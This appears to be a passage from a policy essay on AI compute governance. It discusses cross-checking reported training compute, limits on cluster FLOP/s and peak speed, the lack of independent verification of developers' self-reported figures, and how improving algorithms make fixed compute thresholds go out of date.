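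Counting operations from the model's design doesn't require an estimate of utilisation, but the formula can be wrong too, as NVIDIA's threefold error shows. The European study *Training Compute Thresholds* warns that the count is difficult for complex designs and calls for standard methods. Regulators could ask for both estimates and divide the operations counted from the design by the chips' peak capacity. A result far above 80% would point to a mistake or an unstated number format, while a result of 2% would suggest that the provider had left out part of the work.

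Rules on cluster size raise a different problem, because they limit FLOP/s rather than total operations. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements on AI. One proposal would ban training runs above 10²⁷ operations and clusters above 10²⁰ FLOP/s. About 100,000 H100s reach that FLOP/s limit at their 16-bit peak, or about 50,000 at their 8-bit peak. A cluster at the FLOP/s limit would need about 290 days to do 10²⁷ operations at 40% MFU, and almost three years at 11%.

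Limiting a cluster's peak speed is safer than limiting the speed it achieves, provided that the limit specifies the number format. Inspectors can count chips, but achieved speed depends on software that the owner can change in a day. One NVIDIA team raised utilisation 2.5-fold by turning off a debugging option. A limit on achieved speed would also let a company with bad software own more chips, which it could later use more efficiently. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) recommends considering memory speed as well as peak speed, since two clusters with the same peak can train at very different rates if one is short of bandwidth.

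Better measurements also need independent checks. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), all three jurisdictions it examines rely on compute figures that developers report themselves and have no independent technical way to verify them. Counters in the chips could verify these figures only if regulators could trust that the chips' owners hadn't altered the readings.

A fixed threshold would become outdated even with perfect records. If algorithms improve 3.5-fold a year, a run of 10²⁵ operations in 2029 will be equivalent to about 4 × 10²⁶ operations using today's algorithms, a much larger change than any correction for utilisation could make.
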